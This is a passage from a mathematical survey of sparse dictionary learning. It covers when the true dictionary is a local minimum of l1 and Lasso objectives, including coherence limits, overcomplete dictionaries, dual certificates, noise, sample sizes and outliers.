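In the same example with K = 10, s = 4 and μ = 0.2, ‖B‖*_α is 0.6 and the guaranteed rise is about 0.021 per unit of distance, while the expected l1 norm at D* is about 3.2. The bound is loose, as the actual rise is about 0.13 along the direction that mixes one atom equally into the others. Wang and colleagues also give a radius within which no dictionary has a lower expected cost than D*. It is about 0.0084 here, equivalent to turning a single atom by half a degree, and 0.059, or about 3.4 degrees, for orthogonal atoms with the same K and s. These radii are guaranteed minimums,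 and the true region may be much larger.

### Up to about 1/μ² active atoms

When K is much larger than s, the equal-overlap condition approaches μ√s < 1, or s < 1/μ². (The 2019 preprint of Wang and colleagues states the limit as s < 1/√μ, which contradicts its own formula. For μ = 0.1 the formula allows almost 100 active atoms, and the remark would allow 3.)

The 2010 journal version of *Dictionary Identification* gives the bound μ_2 < 1 − p, which limits the number of atoms K. When all overlaps are equal, μ_2 is √(K − 1) μ, so K can be at most of order 1/μ², however sparse the coefficients are. For K = 1,000 and μ = 0.1, μ_2 is about 3.2, so this older bound fails for every p, but the exact condition holds for up to 84 active atoms per sample.

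Wu and Yu show that about 1/μ² active atoms are safe for any basis of coherence μ, as long as s is not a large fraction of K, because ‖m_k‖*_(s) is at most √s μ. The equal-overlap dictionary shows that no better guarantee is possible from the coherence alone, but some dictionaries allow many more active atoms. If only one pair of atoms overlaps, with inner product μ, the condition is μ < (K − s)/(K − 1), without the factor √s. For K = 100 and μ = 0.3, this allows 70 active atoms, while the equal-overlap dictionary with the same coherence allows 9. So a high coherence that comes from one or two pairs is a poor predictor of how dense the coefficients can be.

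### Comparing the curve with simulation

Wu and Yu tested the boundary on equal-overlap dictionaries with K = 10. For each combination of μ and sparsity, they drew ten batches of N = 2,000 samples, ran alternating minimization on each batch starting from D*, and averaged the distance between the result and D*.

When the error is plotted against μ and sparsity, a fairly clear boundary separates small errors from large ones. Wu and Yu report that their theoretical curve agrees well with this boundary for Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, while the older bound lies well below it. They judge the fit by eye, without a numerical measure. The algorithm also solves a relaxed problem. Wang and colleagues point out that alternating minimization cannot move if it must reproduce the data exactly, because fixing the coefficients also fixes the dictionary.

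The table gives the largest μ that each condition allows for K = 10, calculated from the formulas. The exactly sparse column uses s = 10p.

| p | 2010 bound | Bernoulli-Gaussian boundary | Exactly s-sparse boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

The 2010 bound was already almost exact for dense coefficients, but it is loosest when they are sparse, which is the case sparse coding is meant for.

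The two right-hand columns differ because some samples are denser than average. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model with p = 0.1, a sample has one active atom on average, but some have three or four, and these lower the limit on μ from 1 to 0.73. Wu and Yu prove that the Bernoulli-Gaussian boundary is always the lower one for equal-overlap dictionaries. The gap closes as K grows with p fixed, because the number of active atoms then varies less relative to its average.

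### Non-negative coefficients

Sparse autoencoders usually have non-negative codes, so the random signs assumed so far do not fit them. Wang and colleagues work out the case in which exactly s coefficients are active and each is the absolute value of a Gaussian. If all pairs of atoms have inner product μ, D* is a sharp local minimum when

|μ − (s − 1)/(K − 1)| < (K − s)/(K − 1)

This is the two-atom condition for non-negative coefficients, |p − μ| < 1 − p, with p replaced by (s − 1)/(K − 1), the probability that atom k is on when atom j is. It is equivalent to (2s − K − 1)/(K − 1) < μ < 1.

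Compared with random signs, the √s is gone, because non-negative coefficients do not cancel when every atom receives the same share of atom k. The increase in the l1 objective from that mixing therefore grows in proportion to s, as fast as the decrease. The entries of B also change, to values proportional to (s − 1)/(K − 1) − μ. As with two atoms, frequent co-activation lowers the objective when d_j turns towards d_k, and overlap raises it. The two effects cancel at μ = (s − 1)/(K − 1), where B is zero.

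For K = 10 and s = 4, the lower limit is negative, so any positive μ below 1 satisfies the condition, whereas random signs require μ below 0.33. At s = 6, μ must be above 0.11, which excludes orthogonal atoms. At s = 8, μ must be above 0.56, but random signs require μ below 0.08, so no equal-overlap dictionary is a minimum for both kinds of coefficients.

The relaxation depends on all the overlaps having the same sign. For example, K = 100, s = 9 and μ = 0.5 easily satisfy the relaxed condition. Suppose we flip the sign of half the atoms but keep the coefficients non-negative. Each atom then has inner product 0.5 with about half of the others and −0.5 with the rest. Mixing atom k negatively into the first group and positively into the second lowers the l1 objective for every atom in both groups, and the active coefficients enter the sum with opposite signs, so they partly cancel again. The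 decrease in the objective is now about 1.6 times the increase, so D* is not a local minimum. Much the same √s limit as before therefore applies to a dictionary with overlaps of both signs, even if its coefficients are never negative.

### Limited samples

Wu and Yu also prove a version for N samples, with a margin ε of at most 1/2 on either side of the boundary. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, D* is a local minimum with high probability if

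max over k of ‖m_k‖*_(p) ≤ 1 − p − √(π/2) ε

and with high probability is not one if the left side is at least 1 − p + √(π/2) ε. The s-sparse version has (K − s)/(K − 1) in place of 1 − p. Between the two thresholds the theorem gives no answer.

For a fixed ε, the number of samples needed is of order K log K / p. This removes a factor 1/(1 − p) from the estimate by Gribonval and Schnass, though that factor matters only for dense coefficients. Sparser coefficients allow more overlap between atoms but require more samples, because each atom appears in fewer of them. If the number of active atoms s stays fixed while K grows, p = s/K shrinks and the number of samples needed grows like K² log K.

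As with the earlier theorem, the constants are far too pessimistic for choosing a sample size. For K = 10, p = 0.4 and μ = 0.2, which is well inside the boundary, the probability bound is vacuous until N reaches about 2 million samples. The simulation shows the boundary clearly with 2,000 samples.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the practical requirement with a numerical test for sharp minima. They report that about 20 samples per atom give D* an even chance of being a local minimum for K = 12, 16 and 20. However, their stated settings of μ = 0.5 and s = 5 give μ√s = 1.12. By their own condition, D* is then not a minimum with unlimited data, so the figures are inconsistent with the stated settings and hard to rely on.

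### Cheap bounds on the exact quantity

For a general dictionary, computing ‖m_k‖*_(s) means solving an optimization problem with one constraint for every set of s atoms, which quickly becomes impossible. Wu and Yu give upper and lower bounds that need little more than sorting each atom's inner products by absolute value.

The upper bound for atom k is the square root of the sum of the squares of its s largest inner products. If this is below (K − s)/(K − 1) for every k, D* is a local minimum. The lower bound is the sum of the d largest absolute inner products, multiplied by √(s/(K − 1)) and divided by √d, using the d that gives the largest result. If this bound or the largest single inner product is above (K − s)/(K − 1) for some k, D* is not a local minimum. A tighter lower bound replaces the square roots with averages over random draws of atoms. For 2,000 inner products and s = 1,000,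 calculating these averages took 0.635 seconds on a laptop.

The upper and lower bounds coincide when an atom overlaps with only one other atom, and also when it overlaps equally with all of them. Between these extremes they can differ substantially. Suppose there are 100 atoms in four groups of 25, with inner product 0.25 within a group and 0 between groups. At s = 9, the upper bound is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 and the lower bound is about 0.37. The upper bound is below the threshold of 0.92, so D* is a local minimum, even though μ_2 is 1.22 and the 2010 bound fails at every p. At s = 20, the threshold of 0.81 lies between the lower bound of 0.55 and the upper bound of 1.12, so these easily computed bounds no longer determine whether D* is a local minimum.

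## Does the result hold when there are more atoms than dimensions?

The exact conditions for a basis rely on each signal having only one set of coefficients. When K exceeds d, the atoms are linearly dependent, so a code can be shifted by a nonzero vector n with D*n = 0 without changing the signal. These vectors lie in the null space of D*, which has K − d dimensions if the atoms span the whole space. A proof that D* is a local minimum therefore has to show that no combination of slightly rotating the atoms and shifting the codes lowers the objective. The shift can differ from sample to sample, so for d = 60, K = 100 and 2,300 samples, the null space adds 92,000 free parameters to the dictionary's 5,900.

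When there are more atoms than dimensions, minimizing the l1 norm can give the wrong code even if the dictionary is correct. For example, three unit atoms in the plane, 120 degrees apart, sum to zero, so d₁ + d₂ = −d₃. A point with the true code (1, 1, 0), which has l1 norm 2, can therefore also be written with the code (0, 0, −1), which has l1 norm 1.

Points on a single atom keep their true codes, but the extra atom reduces how much the l1 norm rises when the dictionary turns. Suppose d₁ turns by 0.1 radians towards d₂. If the code for the point at the old d₁ could use only the turned d₁ and d₃, its l1 norm would rise from 1 to about 1.19. If it can also use d₂, the norm rises only to about 1.06. A calculation that treats two of the atoms as a basis can therefore overstate how much the norm rises as the dictionary moves away from D*.

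*On the Local Correctness of l1-minimization for Dictionary Learning* (Geng, Wang and Wright, 2011) was the first paper to prove that D* can be a local minimum for overcomplete dictionaries.

### Replacing the curved constraint by a linear one

Geng and colleagues treat the dictionary D and the codes A as both unknown. They consider all pairs (D, A) with unit-length atoms that reproduce the data exactly, DA = X, where the columns of X are the N samples and the columns of A are their codes. These pairs form a manifold, a smooth curved surface in a high-dimensional space, and they must show that the true pair has the smallest ‖A‖₁ among nearby points on it.

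Near the true pair, the tangent space approximates the manifold, as a plane approximates a small patch of a sphere. Suppose the dictionary moves from D* to D* + tG, and the code of sample i from αᵢ to αᵢ + t hᵢ. Multiplying out and keeping only the terms proportional to t gives the conditions for a tangent direction:

G αᵢ + D* hᵢ = 0 for every sample i

⟨d_k, g_k⟩ = 0 for every atom k

where g_k is the k-th column of G. The second line keeps the atoms at unit length. For a basis, the first line determines hᵢ once G is known. For an overcomplete dictionary, it leaves hᵢ free up to a vector in the null space.

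The linearized problem, which minimizes Σ ‖αᵢ + hᵢ‖₁ over all tangent directions, is convex, unlike the original. If its only solution is the zero direction, then the true pair is a local minimum on the manifold. As with a basis, the l1 norm then increases in proportion to the distance moved, and close enough to the true pair the manifold's curvature is too small to cancel this increase. Conversely, if the true pair is a local minimum, then the zero direction is a solution of the linearized problem, though perhaps not the only one.

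### Dual certificates

To show that no tangent direction lowers the l1 norm, one could in principle check them all. A dual certificate replaces that search. It consists of one vector λᵢ in data space for each sample, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

- **Signs.** ⟨d_k, λᵢ⟩ equals the sign of α_ki if atom k is on in sample i, and lies between −1 and 1 if it is off.
- **Alignment.** For each atom k, the sum Σᵢ α_ki λᵢ is a multiple of d_k.

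Suppose such vectors λᵢ exist. In any tangent direction, G αᵢ + D* hᵢ is zero for every sample, so its inner products with the λᵢ sum to zero. The terms with G add up to Σ_k ⟨g_k, Σᵢ α_ki λᵢ⟩. By alignment, this is a sum of multiples of ⟨g_k, d_k⟩, which are all zero. The remaining part, Σᵢ ⟨D*ᵀλᵢ, hᵢ⟩, is therefore zero too. By the sign condition, D*ᵀλᵢ is a subgradient of the l1 norm at αᵢ, so the l1 norm of αᵢ + hᵢ is at least that of αᵢ plus ⟨D*ᵀλᵢ, hᵢ⟩. These inner products sum to zero over the samples, so the total l1 norm cannot fall.

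The slopes play the same role as the weights between −1 and 1 in the hypercube condition for a basis. For a basis, D*ᵀ is invertible, so any list of K slopes is possible, but for an overcomplete dictionary all K slopes are determined by the d entries of λᵢ. With the three atoms in the plane and the code (1, 1, 0), the vector λ must have inner product 1 with both d₁ and d₂. Its inner product with d₃ = −d₁ − d₂ is then −2, which is below −1, so no certificate exists.

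When s = 1, we can take λᵢ = sign(α_ki) d_k as the certificate, where d_k is the only atom active in sample i. Its inner products with the other atoms have absolute value at most μ, and Σᵢ α_ki λᵢ is a positive multiple of d_k. D* is therefore a local minimum for 1-sparse codes whenever μ < 1 and every atom appears in the data, however many atoms there are.

For larger s, the signs involve one sample at a time, but alignment involves all the samples at once and is difficult to satisfy exactly. Geng and colleagues tighten the bound on inner products with inactive atoms from 1 to 1/2 so that alignment need only hold approximately. With the tighter bound, every coefficient that leaves zero adds at least half its size to the l1 norm. This increase can compensate for a small misalignment, provided that moving the dictionary always forces some zero coefficients to become nonzero. Their balancedness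 property quantifies this condition by requiring that, for every tangent direction G, the total size of the changes to the zero coefficients is at least a constant times the size of G. They prove that this property holds with high probability for random sparse codes, with a constant proportional to 1/‖D*‖², where ‖D*‖ is again the largest factor by which D* stretches a vector.

### Why the usual tool fails

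The linearized problem has the same form as the well-studied problem of recovering a sparse vector from linear measurements. The usual proof that recovery succeeds relies on the restricted isometry property (RIP), the condition that the measurements nearly preserve the length of every sparse vector. Two different sparse vectors then cannot produce nearly the same measurements.

The RIP fails here. Let Π be a permutation that moves every atom, and change the dictionary by G = −D*Π and the codes by ΠA. The two contributions to the data cancel, because −D*ΠA + D*ΠA = 0. This change violates only the length condition, where ⟨d_k, g_k⟩ is the inner product of two different atoms and so at most μ in size. The change in the codes has as many nonzeros as A, yet the constraints map it almost to zero. If D* is orthonormal, they map it exactly to zero, so the RIP fails even in the easiest case for dictionary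 learning. With random signs the l1 norm still rises in this direction, so D* may well be a local minimum, but proving this requires a different argument.

Geng and colleagues modeled their approach on work in low-rank matrix completion, the problem of filling in a low-rank matrix from a few known entries. The analogous property fails there too, since a matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one, but looks like the zero matrix if that entry isn't sampled. David Gross dealt with this using a "golfing scheme", which builds a certificate through successive corrections, as a golfer approaches the hole in several strokes.

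In the dictionary version, the construction handles the samples one at a time. For each sample, it starts with the shortest vector that has the right inner products with the s active atoms. This vector's inner products with inactive atoms are at most 2sμ in absolute value, which is at most 1/4 if sμ ≤ 1/8. The construction then subtracts a correction of length 1/4, orthogonal to the active atoms, in a direction that reduces the misalignment left by earlier samples. Since atoms have unit length, the correction changes the inner products with inactive atoms by at most 1/4, so they stay at most 1/2 in absolute value.

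Each sample adds some new misalignment, and each correction removes some of the existing misalignment. On average, the two effects balance when the misalignment is of order √(K³s/N), in units where the squared coefficients of each atom sum to about one. The theorem's sample size comes from requiring this level to be smaller than the balancedness constant.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 2.1 concerns the s-sparse Gaussian model. If

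s ≤ min(C₁/μ, C₂K)

then the true dictionary and codes are a local minimum of the l1 norm, except with probability at most

C₃ ‖D*‖² √(K³s/N) log N

where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are fixed constants. As long as ‖D*‖ stays bounded, N well above K³s is enough, with some allowance for the logarithm. The squared norm ‖D*‖² is at least K/d, and doubling it roughly quadruples the number of samples.

The bound on the failure probability falls only like 1/√N because the proof controls the average misalignment and then applies Markov's inequality. With K = 100, s = 5, and both C₃ and ‖D*‖ generously set to 1, the bound drops below one only at about 2.3 billion samples. For bases and fixed s, the number of samples needed grows like K² log K, and Geng and colleagues think a more refined analysis might narrow the gap.

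By a classical result, l1 minimization with a known dictionary recovers every s-sparse code if s < (1 + 1/μ)/2, which allows up to 50 active atoms when μ = 0.01. The theorem also allows s of order 1/μ, so having to learn the dictionary reduces the allowed s by only a constant factor. That factor is very large in the proof, however. With its explicit constants, one step requires s(μ + 1/K) to be below about 0.0006, which means more than 1,600 atoms even for s = 1. The theorem is therefore useful for describing orders of growth, but not for testing a particular dictionary.

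Geng and colleagues assume Gaussian coefficients for convenience and say that other symmetric distributions would work too. Their analysis depends more on the coefficients having zero mean and a common variance, so the theorem doesn't cover the non-negative codes of sparse autoencoders. They see no essential obstacle to using Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, although a few samples would be so dense that l1 minimization would not return their true codes.

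### The simulations succeed with far fewer samples

Geng and colleagues also tested whether local minimization of the l1 norm finds D* in synthetic data. They used dictionaries with d = K, d = 0.8K and d = 0.6K, varied K and s, and drew N = 5K log K samples. They ran ten trials per setting and counted a trial as a success if the relative error in the dictionary was below 10⁻⁵.

They report a fairly sharp boundary in all three cases, with success when the codes are sparse enough and failure otherwise. For K = 100, the simulation used about 2,300 samples, whereas K³s is already 5 million at s = 5, so the K³s requirement seems to come from the proof technique rather than the problem.

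The paper does not say where the algorithm starts, so we cannot tell from the results whether it finds D* or starts there and stays. At d = 0.6K, the dictionaries are also only mildly overcomplete, with 1.7 atoms per dimension.

### From 1/μ to 1/μ²

For bases, up to about 1/μ² active atoms are safe. The difference from 1/μ matters more for overcomplete dictionaries, because their coherence cannot be arbitrarily small. The K × K matrix of inner products has rank at most d, which forces

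μ² ≥ (K − d) / (d(K − 1))

With K = 2,000 atoms in d = 1,000 dimensions, the coherence μ is at least 0.022. The classical bound then allows at most 22 active atoms, while 1/μ² can be as large as about 2,000. When K is a fixed multiple of d, a limit of order 1/μ allows at most on the order of √d active atoms, while a limit of order 1/μ² could allow a number proportional to d.

The 1/μ in the theorem comes from the sign condition, where the proof assumes the worst possible signs. Those signs can be very rare. For example, take d + 1 equally spread atoms in d dimensions, for which μ = 1/d. The atoms sum to zero, so adding a small amount c to every coefficient leaves the signal unchanged. It changes the l1 norm by c times the difference between the numbers of positive and negative coefficients, plus |c| times the number of zeros. The true code is therefore l1-minimal exactly when that difference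 is no larger than the number of zeros. For d = 99 and K = 100, a code whose coefficients all have the same sign fails to be l1-minimal as soon as s exceeds 50, which matches the classical bound. With random signs and s = 60, only about 3 samples in 100 million fail.

Still, with enough data, some sample's true code will not have the smallest l1 norm among the codes that reproduce it. One can then lower the l1 norm by changing that sample's code while keeping D* fixed, so the true dictionary and codes together are not a local minimum. D* can nonetheless be a local minimum of the l1 criterion C(D), which uses the code with the smallest l1 norm for each signal. This distinction does not arise for a basis. Geng and colleagues expect D* to remain a local minimum when s is far above 1/μ, even if l1 minimization no longer recovers the true codes of many samples. They think golfing could help prove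 this, but the balancedness property would need more work.

Wu and Yu conjecture that 1/μ² is also the right order for overcomplete dictionaries. Their proof doesn't carry over because it starts from a closed formula for the expected l1 norm, and no such formula exists when each signal requires a separate minimization over codes. As partial support, they cite a 2015 result by Karin Schnass, who proved approximate local recovery of overcomplete dictionaries with up to order 1/μ² active atoms, but for a different objective. A limited literature search found neither a proof nor a refutation of the conjecture for the l1 criterion.

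## What do a Lasso penalty, noise, outliers and limited data change?

The local-minimum results for bases and overcomplete dictionaries require the codes to reproduce the data exactly, which noise rules out. For the Lasso objective, the question is whether some local minimum lies within distance r of D*, and how small r can be. As before, distance is measured over all entries of D.

Jenatton, Gribonval and Bach (2012) gave the first result for noisy data in *Local stability and robustness of sparse dictionary learning in the presence of noise*. Gribonval and colleagues later rewrote that paper as *Sparse and spurious*, with different assumptions on the coefficients, stronger conclusions and an analysis of outliers.

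### The penalty rounds off the kink

With two orthonormal atoms and a sample x = a d₁, where a > λ, the best Lasso code at D* gives d₁ the coefficient a − λ and d₂ the coefficient zero. Rotating d₁ by a small angle t towards d₂ makes the reconstruction miss the sample by about (a − λ)|t| in the direction of d₂. Under the l1 criterion, d₂ needs a nonzero coefficient to correct any such error, however small, so the l1 norm rises in proportion to |t|. Under the Lasso, d₂ becomes active only when the error in its direction exceeds λ. As long as (a − λ)|t| < λ, d₂ stays at zero and the cost rises by only about ½a(a − λ)t².

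The Lasso penalty turns the sharp minimum of the l1 criterion into a smooth bowl whose width is proportional to λ. With a = 1 and λ = 0.1, the bowl extends to about 0.11 radians, or 6 degrees, and beyond it the cost grows roughly in proportion to the angle. A small steady pull in one direction shifts the bottom of the bowl, although it would not move a sharp minimum. The analysis of the Lasso case therefore compares the size of such pulls with the curvature of the bowl.

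### From a closed-form code to a local minimum

The Lasso cost of a sample is itself the result of a minimization over codes, which makes it hard to study as a function of D. The minimization can be solved explicitly if one knows which coefficients are nonzero and what signs they have. Let J be the set of active atoms, D_J the matrix of those atoms and e the list of their signs. For codes with these signs the l1 norm is ⟨e, α_J⟩, which is linear. The objective is then quadratic, and setting its gradient to zero gives

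α_J = (D_JᵀD_J)⁻¹(D_Jᵀx − λe)

This is the least-squares solution minus a shrinkage term, λ(D_JᵀD_J)⁻¹e. Substituting it back gives the cost as an explicit function of the dictionary:

φ(D) = ½‖x‖² − ½(D_Jᵀx − λe)ᵀ(D_JᵀD_J)⁻¹(D_Jᵀx − λe)

Both papers set J and e to the support and signs of the true code. With this choice, φ is smooth in D near D*, and it equals the Lasso cost wherever the Lasso solution has the same signs as the true code.

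The next step is to compare φ at a nearby dictionary D with φ at D*, averaged over the data. Gribonval and colleagues assume that every set of s atoms is equally likely to be active. Given the set, they assume that different coefficients are uncorrelated, as are their signs, and that each coefficient is uncorrelated with the signs of the others. Writing E[α²] and E|α| for averages over active coefficients, the expected change is

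½E[α²] · E_J tr(D*_Jᵀ(I − P_J)D*_J) − λE|α| · E_J tr(I − D_J⁺D*_J) + ½λ² · E_J tr(H*_J − H_J)

P_J projects onto the span of the moved atoms, D_J⁺ gives least-squares coefficients, H_J is (D_JᵀD_J)⁻¹, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the part of the signal that now lies outside the span of the moved atoms, and it grows with the square of the distance. The other two terms come from the penalty and can fall in proportion to the distance, but only if the atoms overlap.

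White noise doesn't appear in this formula because any s linearly independent atoms from any dictionary span s dimensions and so capture the same expected noise energy. The assumptions exclude noise that is stronger in some directions, which would favour atoms closer to those directions.

Bounding the three terms gives, for every dictionary at distance r from D*,

expected rise ≥ (E[α²]/8) · (s/K) · r · (r − C_min λ̄)

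where λ̄ = λ/E|α| is the penalty relative to a typical coefficient, and C_min measures how strongly the penalty can pull the atoms away from D*. The rise is positive once r exceeds C_min λ̄.

This calculation is about φ, so the proof must also show that the Lasso solution keeps the true signs. A sufficient condition is that every active coefficient is at least 2λ in size and that

‖x − Dα‖ < λ(1 − 2μ_s)

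where α is the true code and μ_s, the cumulative coherence of D, is the largest sum of absolute inner products between one atom and s others. The difference x − Dα is (D* − D)α + ε, so moving the dictionary has the same effect as adding noise. If M_α is the largest possible length of a code and M_ε the largest possible length of the noise vector, its length is at most rM_α + M_ε. The cumulative coherence also grows a little as D moves. Allowing for that, the signs are right whenever

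r < (2/7) · (λ(1 − 2μ_s) − M_ε) / M_α

with μ_s now that of D*.

The last step is to show that a local minimum exists near D*. The dictionaries within distance r of D* form a closed and bounded set, and the objective is continuous, so it has a lowest point there. Every dictionary on the boundary has a higher objective value than D*, so the lowest point is in the interior and is therefore a local minimum. The argument doesn't locate it more precisely than within r of D*.

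### The theorem and its constants

Let V = ‖D*ᵀD* − I‖_F, the square root of the sum of squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different atoms. As before, ‖D*‖ is the largest stretch factor of D*. Let α_min be the smallest size of an active coefficient. Theorem 1 of Gribonval and colleagues concerns the population objective and assumes:

- **Overlap:** μ_s(D*) ≤ 1/4.
- **Sparsity:** s ≤ K / (16(‖D*‖ + 1)²).
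- **Coefficients:** α_min > 0, M_α is finite, and E[α²] / (M_α E|α|) > 84(‖D*‖ + 1)(s/K)V / (1 − 2μ_s).
- **Penalty:** λ ≤ α_min/4.
- **Noise:** M_ε/M_α < (7/2)(C_max − C_min)λ̄.

The two constants are

C_min = 24 · ((E|α|)²/E[α²]) · (‖D*‖ + 1) · (s/K) · V

C_max = (2/7) · (E|α|/M_α) · (1 − 2μ_s)

The population objective then has a local minimum within r of D* for every r between C_min λ̄ and C_max λ̄ that satisfies M_ε/M_α < (7/2)(C_max λ̄ − r). The third assumption ensures that C_min is below C_max, and the noise condition ensures that at least one such r exists.

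These assumptions exclude the Gaussian coefficients used in most of the noiseless theory, because Gaussian values can be arbitrarily close to zero and arbitrarily large. The Lasso would set a coefficient much smaller than λ to zero, and a very large coefficient would turn a small change in the dictionary into a large error. The active coefficients still need not be independent or follow any particular distribution.

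With its constants included, the theorem does not cover the practical case of 256 atoms for image patches of 8 × 8 pixels. Gribonval and colleagues show that their third assumption limits K to the order of d², and they point out that this limit allows that case. But for d = 64 and K = 256, ‖D*‖ is at least 2 and V is at least 27.7, so the right side of the coefficient condition is at least 27s, while the left side can never exceed 1.

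Suppose a dictionary consists of two orthonormal bases, every inner product between an atom of one and an atom of the other has size 1/√d, and the coefficients are ±1. The theorem then needs about 42,000 atoms if one is active and about 2.7 million if four are. For independent coefficients of bounded size, the allowed number of active atoms s grows like K^(1/3) in dictionaries of this kind, where K is the total number of atoms. It can grow like √K if the active coefficients always have the same set of sizes and one of them dominates, but Gribonval and colleagues note that such codes are in a sense much sparser than s suggests. Without noise, a basis can have up to about 1/μ² active atoms, which would be proportional to d for μ = 1/√d.

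### How the radius depends on λ and the noise

Both ends of the range for r are proportional to λ. For the pair of orthonormal bases with K = 65,536, one active atom per sample and coefficients of ±1, the theorem places a local minimum within about 0.23λ of D*. At the largest allowed penalty, λ = 0.25, that bound is about 0.057.

Without noise, λ can be as small as one likes, so a local minimum exists arbitrarily close to D*. Gribonval and colleagues conclude that D* itself is a local minimum of the l1 criterion, as Geng and colleagues did for a different class of coefficients. For a fixed λ, the theorem guarantees only a local minimum within a distance of D* proportional to λ.

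Noise sets a minimum value for λ. The condition for correct signs requires λ(1 − 2μ_s) to exceed the noise length M_ε, and the coefficient condition limits λ to at most α_min/4. A suitable λ therefore exists only if M_ε is below α_min(1 − 2μ_s)/4. The guaranteed radius r grows with λ, which must grow with the noise, so r is proportional to the noise level. It is smaller when the atoms overlap less.

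The condition is stricter than it looks because M_ε is the length of the whole noise vector. If each of 1,000 entries has noise of standard deviation σ, the vector is about 32σ long, so σ must be below α_min/126 even for orthonormal atoms. The noise along any one atom is only of size σ, so the true requirement is probably much milder.

When the atoms are orthonormal, V and C_min are both zero, so the range for r extends down to zero at a fixed λ. In this case, if s ≤ K/64 and M_ε < λ ≤ α_min/4, the population objective has a local minimum exactly at D*, despite the noise and the shrinkage.

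The 2012 theorem did not achieve this. Jenatton and colleagues allowed unbounded coefficients with Gaussian-like tails, so a few samples always have coefficients too large for the sign argument. They bounded the damage from those samples instead. The resulting radius is of order

max{ Kγ(exp(−γ²/2) + √(dK log N / N)), (σ/σ_α)√d }

where 1/γ = ‖D*‖sμ and σ_α is the scale of the coefficients. The exponential term stays even with no noise and unlimited data, a consequence they called disappointing and attributed to their proof technique. For orthogonal atoms a separate theorem removes the exponential term but keeps the noise term. Bounded coefficients, which Karin Schnass had suggested, later made the sign argument hold for every sample and removed the exponential term.

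### Which way shrinkage tilts the atoms

The theorem limits the distance from the true dictionary to the minimum but doesn't give the direction, which can be calculated in simple cases. If we move atom d_k by a small vector g, the cost changes to first order by −α̂_k⟨R, g⟩, where α̂_k is the Lasso coefficient and R = x − Dα̂ is the residual. The change in the code has no first-order effect because the code is already optimal. Each sample therefore pulls d_k towards its residual if α̂_k is positive and pushes it away if α̂_k is negative.

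For orthonormal atoms without noise, the Lasso shrinks every active coefficient by λ and leaves the residual

R = Σ λ sign(α_j) d_j, summed over the active atoms

The part of the pull along d_k has no effect because d_k has fixed length. The average pull of d_k towards another atom d_j is λE[α̂_k sign(α_j)], and only samples in which both atoms are active contribute to it. If the signs are symmetric and independent, the positive and negative contributions cancel and d_k stays where it is.

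If the coefficients are never negative, nothing cancels. The pull is λ times the probability that both atoms are on, times the average of α_k − λ in those samples. It is positive, so d_k tilts towards d_j, and by the same argument d_j tilts towards d_k. Samples in which one of the two atoms is on alone resist the tilt, because turning the atom costs about ½a²t² in each. For small λ, balancing the two effects gives a tilt of about

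t ≈ λ · (P(both on) / P(only k on)) · (E[a] / E[a²])

in radians, where a is the size of an active coefficient and both atoms are equally common.

Suppose all coefficients are 1, λ = 0.1, each atom is on alone in 10 percent of samples, and both are on in 5 percent. The formula gives a tilt of 0.05 radians for each atom. Minimizing the exact expected cost gives 0.044 radians, or 2.5 degrees, so the learned atoms are 85 degrees apart instead of 90. More data would not reduce the tilt, because it is already present in the expected cost. Halving λ roughly halves the tilt.

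With coefficients of 1 and small λ, the tilt reaches the edge of the smooth region, at about λ, when the atoms are on together as often as each is on alone. For independent activations, this happens at p = 0.5. Orthogonal atoms with non-negative coefficients also stop being a minimum of the l1 criterion at this point. Below it, the l1 minimum is exactly at D*, while the Lasso minimum is shifted from D* by an amount proportional to λ.

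Overlapping atoms are displaced even when the signs are random, but in the other direction, so on average they move apart. If two atoms with inner product μ > 0 are active together, the shrinkage of α₁ leaves a residual along d₁ − μd₂, which leans away from d₂. C_min contains the factors s/K and V because the displacement requires both atoms to be active and its size depends on μ. When s = 1, two atoms are never active together, so the residual points along the active atom and the minimum is exactly at D*. The theorem still gives a distance of 0.23λ in the example with 65,536 atoms, so in that case its lower limit on r is an artifact of the proof.

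The theorem requires uncorrelated signs, so it does not cover non-negative codes such as those of sparse autoencoders. Shrinkage also affects trained autoencoders, but their encoders compute codes differently.

### How many samples the Lasso result needs

To carry the result from the population objective to N samples, one needs the average cost over the samples to stay close to its expectation for all dictionaries at distance r simultaneously. Theorem 2 of Gribonval and colleagues gives a local minimum within r of D*, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−u), if

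N > C₀ (dK + u) K² · (M_α²/E‖α‖²)² · ((r + b + b²)/(r − C_min λ̄))²

where b = M_ε/M_α + λ̄ and C₀ is a fixed constant. The factor dK is the number of entries in the dictionary. The factor K² arises because each atom is active in only a fraction s/K of the samples, which makes the rise in cost small compared with the random fluctuations.

The last factor determines how N depends on precision. Without noise, λ can shrink together with r, so the numerator and denominator shrink at the same rate and about dK³ samples suffice for any precision. Gribonval and colleagues get this result by bounding the fluctuation of the difference in the objective between D and D*, which shrinks as D approaches D*. Bounding the fluctuation of the objective by one fixed number would be simpler, but the required number of samples would keep growing as r went to zero.

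With noise, b cannot go to zero. For orthonormal atoms, the required number of samples N becomes about dK³ · (M_ε/(M_α r))², so quadrupling N halves the guaranteed distance r. For other dictionaries, r also cannot go below C_min λ̄, however large N is.

The constant in the proof is so large that the explicit bounds require about 8 × 10¹⁴ samples even for 64 orthonormal atoms without noise, with one active atom per sample and coefficients of ±1. The formula is therefore useful only for showing how the required number of samples grows.

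### Outliers

The revised paper also allows outliers, which are training vectors unrelated to D*. The Lasso cost of any vector x lies between 0 and ½‖x‖², because the all-zero code costs ½‖x‖². Changing the dictionary can therefore lower the total cost of the outliers by at most half their total squared length. If that is less than the total rise in cost of the ordinary samples when D* is replaced by any dictionary at distance r, D* still has a lower cost than all those dictionaries, and there is still a local minimum within distance r of D*.

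Putting in the expected rise gives the condition

‖X_out‖²_F / N_in ≤ E‖α‖² · [ (1/(4K))(1 − C_min λ̄/r) − C₁√((dK + u)/N_in) ] · r²

where the term with C₁ accounts for the limited number of samples. The tolerated energy shrinks with r². For 100 orthonormal atoms, r = 0.01 and unlimited data, it is E‖α‖²/4,000,000 per ordinary sample, or about one outlier of typical energy for every 4 million ordinary samples.

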